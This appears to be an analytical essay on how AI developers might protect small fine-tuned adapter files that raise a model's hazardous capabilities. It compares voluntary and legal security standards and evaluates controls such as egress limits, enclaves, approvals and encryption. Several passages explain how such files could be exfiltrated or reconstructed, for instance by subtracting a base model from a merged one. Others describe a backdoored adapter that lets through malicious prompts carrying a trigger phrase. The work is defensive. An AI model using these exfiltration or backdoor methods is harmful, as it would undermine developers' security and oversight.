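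A ban on possession also applies to people who want to study the files. In November 2025, the government proposed an amendment to let authorised organisations test AI models for their ability to produce such images. A similar ban on weapons adapters would need an exception for the testers who make them, with storage rules to prevent leaks.

The offence doesn't apply to either test file, because both files concern weapons. The nearest British equivalent for a cyber adapter is the Computer Misuse Act 1990, which is already in force. It makes it a crime to make or supply an "article", which can be any program or electronic data, intending it to be used for hacking. A criminal who distributed a stolen cyber adapter could be guilty, but the testing team that failed to secure it would not be, because the team didn't intend it to be used for hacking.

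### The texts compared

"Inferred" means that the wording fits the file without naming adapters.

| Text | Force | Closed-model adapter | Public-model adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA definition of weights | None | Inferred; fine-tuned weights are explicit | Inferred |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (2025) | Voluntary | Inferred, but not against insiders with access to the weights | Silent |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Voluntary | Inferred, most clearly from "modified model weights" | Silent |
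| OpenAI (April 2025) and Google DeepMind (September 2025) frameworks | Voluntary | Inferred | Silent |
| RAND security levels | Voluntary | Inferred, though the file is not large | Silent; the exclusion concerns copies of the base |
| Thiergart and colleagues, SL5 draft | Voluntary | Inferred, under any of three categories | Inferred, if the organisation designates the adapted model |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary route to a binding duty | Inferred | Silent; depends on whether it is a separate model |
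| SB 53, California | Binding | Inferred | Inferred, if the base exceeds 10²⁶ operations |
| RAISE Act, New York | Binding from January 2027 | Inferred | Inferred, with the same limit |
| US export rule of January 2025 | Not enforced | Inferred | Silent |
| UK offence on image tools | Criminal law, once in force | Does not apply; explicit for files made to create child abuse images | Does not apply, with the same exception |

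## Should adapters be guarded like frontier weights, and which controls work on small files?

An adapter's owner has to decide where to keep it and who may open it, whatever a standard calls it. Most controls that protect model weights work on files of any size. The exception is the egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a secure network in a given time. Anthropic has put preliminary egress limits around the systems that hold its weights, and describes them as more unusual and experimental than its other ASL-3 controls.

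Anthropic's limit on the rate of outgoing data depends on a model's combined weights being "substantial in size". A thief would need a long time to send them out, and the unusual traffic might alert the company before the copy was complete. Anthropic expects to lower its limits until stealing the weights unnoticed becomes very difficult, even for an attacker who has otherwise compromised its systems.

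In *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued for limiting how much data can leave a data centre. Most digital secrets, such as emails and source code, take up little space, but model weights are very large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than that, whatever the method. According to the discussion of Greenblatt's piece, the core assumption is that the data a company normally sends out is similar in scale to its weights.

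An adapter is far smaller than that. The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the rate. At 1 megabit per second, which is an example and not any company's actual limit, the results are:

- 2-terabyte model: 16 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days
- 88-megabyte adapter: 704 million bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 704 seconds, or about 12 minutes

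The 88-megabyte adapter belongs to a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The files that go with a trillion-parameter model such as Kimi K2 vary much more:

| File for Kimi K2 | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter on the attention matrices only | about 100 MB | 13 minutes |
| Adapter on every expert, rank 2 | about 2.5 GB | 5.6 hours |
| Adapter on every expert, rank 16 | about 20 GB | 2 days |
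| One-bit diff | about 125 GB | 12 days |
| The model, or an uncompressed diff | about 2 TB | 185 days |

An egress limit might give a security team time to notice larger files leaving, but the smaller adapters would be gone within minutes. To make the 88-megabyte file take 185 days, the company would have to cut the rate to 44 bits per second. At that rate, it could send only five or six characters of text per second, which could hardly serve a single customer.

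Security planners therefore can't rely on an egress limit to protect an ordinary adapter. The limit still helps indirectly, because setting it up forced Anthropic to learn how data leaves its systems, and that knowledge helps the company protect files of every size.

### Keeping the file where it was made

A team can train and test the adapter inside a weight enclave and let only the scores out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out summaries, but to save bandwidth. In the illustrative project with 104 files, this rule would eliminate the copies on the outside tracker, the private hub and the laptops. The storage bucket and the archive would have to move into the enclave.

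Enclaves would slow researchers down. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside them and require staff to test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs there. This would slow elicitation more than most work, because elicitation involves a lot of trial and error and even a three-line change to a test script would have to be tested and signed.

The enclave could also make some tests less realistic. In the SL5 draft, the whole network around it is cut off from the outside world, so the web browser that helped gpt-oss in OpenAI's biology tests would be of little use. Testers would have to copy reference material into the enclave or accept a score that may understate the danger.

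An enclave doesn't stop theft by someone who works inside it. It also protects only what the organisation puts there, and a team that tests a public model may not have an enclave.

### Approvals and logs

Anthropic employees who need access to weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief who has stolen one employee's password can't meet these conditions, and an employee who wants to steal a file has to deceive or recruit a colleague.

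Thiergart and colleagues also want at least one participant in any operation on a covered model to come from the most closely vetted group of staff. A developer can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic secret, so that neither person can unlock the file alone.

Two-party approval suits rare events, such as moving a model to a new data centre. A team that compares 30 checkpoints may load adapters dozens of times a day, and with that many requests the second person will probably stop reading the reasons. Approving a day's work in advance is more practical but gives weaker protection, because copying a small file takes only minutes. Two-party approval also fails if both people take part in the theft.

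Access logs record who opened a file and when. They add almost no work for researchers, although staff may dislike being monitored and the company needs people to read the alerts. Logs can discourage theft and help investigators afterwards, but they don't prevent copying, and a theft may look like an ordinary test in the log.

Anthropic's monitoring includes honeypots, which are decoys that no one has a legitimate reason to touch. A testing team could do the same by storing a worthless adapter under a tempting name and investigating any attempt to open it.

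### Encryption and where the key lives

If the key is kept somewhere else, encryption stops a thief who takes a backup drive or gets into a storage bucket from reading the adapter stored there. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chips in a weight enclave to hold the keys in secure hardware that the host computer can't read. The chip decrypts the data internally and encrypts it again before the host can access it. This is a form of confidential computing, which Anthropic describes as protecting data while a program is using it, inside hardware that can prove what it is running.

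A developer can't simply buy all of this today. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the host's processor, and that chip makers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Encrypted processing also makes experiments harder to debug because researchers can't inspect the weights directly.

*LoREnc* (2026) applies a similar idea to models on users' own devices. It encrypts parts of both the base model and the adapter, and keeps the keys in protected hardware. The method is meant to make reconstructing the weights impractical rather than mathematically impossible. It doesn't cover stolen keys or attacks that measure physical signals from the chip.

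Encrypting the finished file may also come too late if the developer trained the adapter with an outside partner. Some protocols let one party train a private adapter on another party's data while hiding much of the calculation from both. *VeilTune* (2026) found that every protocol it attacked revealed enough during training for the data owner to make a usable copy of the adapter. On the hardest of four language tasks, the copies gave the same answer as the original 83 to 93 per cent of the time, compared with at most 72 per cent for a local comparison model. The test used a small language model and ordinary tasks. A developer that trains alone doesn't share this information with anyone.

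Encryption can also solve much of the recall problem. If the team encrypts every copy with one key, destroying that key makes all the copies unreadable, including forgotten backups. The chance of a complete recall then rises from the 35 per cent calculated earlier to 99 per cent, assuming that destroying the key is as likely to succeed as deleting one file and that no one has saved a decrypted copy or a copy of the key.

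### Saving fewer files for less time

The easiest way for a team to protect adapter files is to save fewer of them. If the illustrative project kept one checkpoint from each run instead of five, it would have 32 files instead of 104. If it also kept everything on the training cluster and the four evaluation machines, it would have 10, and the chance of deleting them all would rise from the original 35 per cent to about 90 per cent.

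Researchers save checkpoints because a run may crash and because the best version often isn't the last one. A team can recover from crashes by overwriting a single temporary checkpoint, but it can go back to an earlier version only if it saved that version.

Deleting an adapter after the tests limits how long it can be stolen. If the risk of theft is the same every week, keeping the file for two weeks instead of two years cuts the total risk roughly fiftyfold. The main drawback is that nobody can repeat the tests. An outside reviewer who doubts the results would have to ask for the adapter to be retrained, which could be very expensive for one that makes the model more skilled.

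Keeping the training data and code would make that possible, but they would need similar protection. Deletion can also conflict with ordinary good practice, since RAND recommends regular backups of model weights alongside encryption and storage on secure servers. A backup schedule designed for a production model can preserve a dangerous adapter for years without anyone noticing. The simplest solution is to leave elicited variants out of routine backups and deliberately decide on any exceptions.

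Deletion also needs checking, because removing a file from a folder often leaves the data on the drive. The team needs a list of where the copies are, confirmation that each one is gone, and a way to destroy old drives. Deletion doesn't affect copies someone took earlier.

### Does it help to keep only merged models?

A team might delete its adapters and keep only merged models, since a 2-terabyte file is much harder to get past an egress limit. This could stop a thief who can copy files but can't run programs on the company's machines.

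Merging an adapter into its base model doesn't protect it from anyone who can process both the merged model and the base, because subtracting the base from the merged model recovers the adapter's change. Apart from small rounding errors, that change is still low-rank, so it fits in a small file. If the base is public, a thief needs to steal only the merged model.

Merging also takes a lot of storage. Thirty merged versions of a 2-terabyte model would take up 60 terabytes, and if the base is closed, each version would need the same protection as the frontier weights. Access rules have to cover the base and fine-tuned models as a pair, even if the developer never made an adapter, because anyone who can read both can compute the diff.

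### Lessons from protecting algorithmic insights

RAND has examined a similar problem with secrets that may be even smaller. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) discuss the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, such as a new training method. They warn that some of the most valuable insights have no natural "size defense" and could leak in a phone call or at a party.

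Drawing on 20 experts, they identified 44 ways to steal insights and defined five insight security levels, or ISLs. The levels match the five kinds of attacker in RAND's scheme for weights. The table picks out measures that would also help protect an adapter:

| Level | Attacker | Some of the measures | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring on important machines | Very small |
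| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Disk encryption, access by role, sharing only with teams that need the material | Small |
| ISL3 | Crime groups and insiders | Sensitivity labels, temporary access, secure deletion, no personal devices or removable drives | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | State agencies' standard operations | Two-person access, isolated networks, copies that expire | Changes how the organisation works |
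| ISL5 | State agencies' top-priority operations | Vetted staff, no remote work, nobody in more than one top-level compartment | Severe |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude model weights from their definition of an insight, so they don't offer these levels as a standard for adapters. Like an insight, an adapter is too small for volume limits to protect, but it is also a specific file that a company can keep in one place, as it can with a model. No one can memorize an 88-megabyte file, so the ISL4 restrictions on travel and the ISL5 living quarters on site would add little. Rules about laptops, removable drives and expiring copies would be more useful.

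Their general method also applies to adapters. They say that protecting an insight requires first securing the related model's weights adequately, then adding further measures. They leave the choice of security level to the organisation, and suggest considering how much harm the insight could enable and how likely others are to discover it independently. These two factors are close to the gain and the share of capable attackers in the earlier calculation of marginal risk.

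The experts agreed more about the lower security levels than the higher ones. Few denied that the strictest measures worked or that they were expensive, but the experts disagreed about when the secret was worth the expense. Testing teams are likely to have the same argument, and controls that slow their work may also leave a company knowing less about what its models can do.

### What scanners and proofs check

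Researchers have also built tools that inspect adapters, mainly to protect the people who use those adapters. Lelle trained adapters to recognise malicious prompts and gave some of them a backdoor. With 25 poisoned examples in its training data, about 4 per cent of the total, an adapter let through every malicious prompt that contained a trigger phrase. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95 per cent.

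Lelle then tried two ways to find the backdoored adapters:

- A behavioural scanner runs each adapter with a set of trial phrases and looks for unusual failures. It separated the adapters perfectly when some phrases resembled the trigger. When none did, it caught 83 to 87 per cent of the bad adapters without a false alarm.
- A weight scanner doesn't run the model. It measures how unevenly the changes are spread across the adapter's matrices, and it separated the same 34 adapters perfectly.

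The behavioural scanner also worked on a larger model without adjustment. The weight scanner's score on that model fell from a perfect 1.00 to 0.65, where 0.50 is chance. The behavioural scanner is therefore more portable, but it needs the base model.

A testing team would learn little from scanning its own elicited variant, because it already knows what the variant does. A reliable scanner might help a company find unlabelled adapters in old storage or help a hub spot a dangerous upload, but it would not stop anyone from copying the files.

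Shang and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks*, check a different property: whether fine-tuning stayed within an agreed limit. In their example, a company hires a cloud service to fine-tune a model and permits only changes of rank 4 or lower. The service publishes cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes, to the base and fine-tuned models, then supplies a proof that the difference between them is within the limit. The customer can check the proof without seeing any weights, and a service that secretly made a rank-20 change would almost certainly fail the check. Other versions of the proof can verify limits on the size of the change or the number of weights changed.

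Limiting an adapter's rank doesn't limit how dangerous it can be. Shang and Chen state that their proofs don't certify that a model behaves safely, because a small change can have a large effect. The 26-byte mathematics adapter described earlier has a rank of at most 2, so it would pass the rank-4 test.

They also suggest that backdoors usually need larger or higher-rank changes than normal fine-tuning. Lelle's results only partly support this. With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked about half the time at rank 8 and every time at rank 16, which is an ordinary rank for an adapter.

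A proof could help a developer confirm that a contractor had changed only what it was supposed to change. It would not protect against theft, because a stolen adapter works equally well with or without a valid proof.

### How strict should the protection be?

No published source appears to defend a general rule for adapters. The four positions below are therefore constructed from premises that RAND and others have stated about weights, insights and open models.

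One argument for giving adapters the same security as frontier weights is that RAND uses "weights" for "all learnable parameters" that come from a model's training, which, read broadly, includes adapters. A single rule is also easy to follow, because nobody has to decide whether a particular file is dangerous enough to need the enclave. But RAND's reason for protecting weights is that a thief who has them gets direct access to the developer's most valuable work, and an adapter for a closed model doesn't provide that access. The rule would also require the same security for an adapter that teaches a model the company's house style as for one that helps with a biological weapon.

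Another view is that adapters need stricter rules than full models. It draws on Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who say small secrets are harder to protect, and Thiergart and colleagues, who require other controls wherever a volume limit doesn't work. If two files could do equal harm and one is much easier to steal, identical controls leave that one less secure. Often the two files couldn't do equal harm, which weakens the case for stricter rules. Even so, a company that applies its rules for weights to adapters loses the benefit of the egress limit, so it has to add another control to keep the same level of protection.

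Supporters of lighter protection could point out that Anthropic's reason for guarding weights doesn't apply to an adapter for a closed model, because a thief can't run the adapter alone, and that many people can make a cheap adapter for a public model. Security staff and researchers' patience are limited, so a company might do better to focus on protecting the base model. This works well for files that only reduce refusals, but badly for an expensive adapter, which a thief can keep until the base model leaks or its developer releases it. Guarding the base also doesn't help if it is already public.

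The remaining option is to set the protection by what the adapter and its base model can do together. Tse and colleagues' advice to judge open models by marginal risk supports this, as do the factors that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list for insights. This option directs effort to the files that could do the most harm. But a team has to test an adapter to learn how dangerous it is, and it needs to protect the file before then. People who want to get on with their work also have a reason to classify files as harmless. The rule would need strict protection by default from the first training step, and a second person would have to agree before anyone relaxed it. The team would also have to reassess the adapter whenever the base model's status changed.

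### Four cases

Each of the first three positions applies one answer to every hazardous adapter, so each can be judged by the cases where that answer is wrong. The last column shows what the joint-hazard rule would require instead.

| Case | Same as frontier weights | Stricter | Lighter | Set by joint hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed base, cheap adapter | More than necessary, but easy to apply | Excessive | Adequate | Light, with strict control over loading |
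| Closed base, costly adapter | Suitable | Justified if the base may be released | Too weak | Same as the base |
| Public base, cheap adapter | Excessive | Excessive | Suitable | Light, after an initial period |
| Public base, costly adapter | Suitable only with a substitute for egress limits | Suitable | Dangerous | As strict as for an equally capable closed model, plus that substitute |

An adapter that only stops a closed model from refusing is of little value to a thief, even one who has the base weights. The greater danger is an employee or intruder who loads the adapter on the company's own servers, so the right to load adapters needs more protection than the file. Training had to happen near the base weights anyway, so leaving the adapter there until the tests end adds little work.

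An adapter for the same model is different if it was built with expert biology data and a seven-figure training run, because it could save a great deal of work for someone who later gets the base. A thief needs both files, so it makes sense to protect the adapter like the base. Before releasing the base weights, the developer should also delete the adapter or move it to the stricter treatment for public models, so the release plan needs to cover adapters as well as the base.

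When the base model is public and an adapter that reduces refusals is cheap to train, strict security mostly protects a file whose equivalent other people will soon publish. Encrypting the adapter, deleting it after a short time and not sharing it are enough in most cases, except in the short period after the release of an unusually capable open model.

The hardest case is a costly adapter that gives a public model a serious new ability in a hazardous field. Because the base model is public, it has no security level the team can apply to the adapter. The team should instead start with the protections it would give a closed model with the same ability, and add stricter limits on copies and access because the adapter is too small for egress limits to work. It could relax these limits once ordinary open models have the same ability.

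A university group or small company might not have an enclave, a second approver or chips that store keys securely. It could do the work inside a better-protected organisation, or it could train the adapter, test it and delete it within days. If it can't do either, it has a good reason not to make the adapter.
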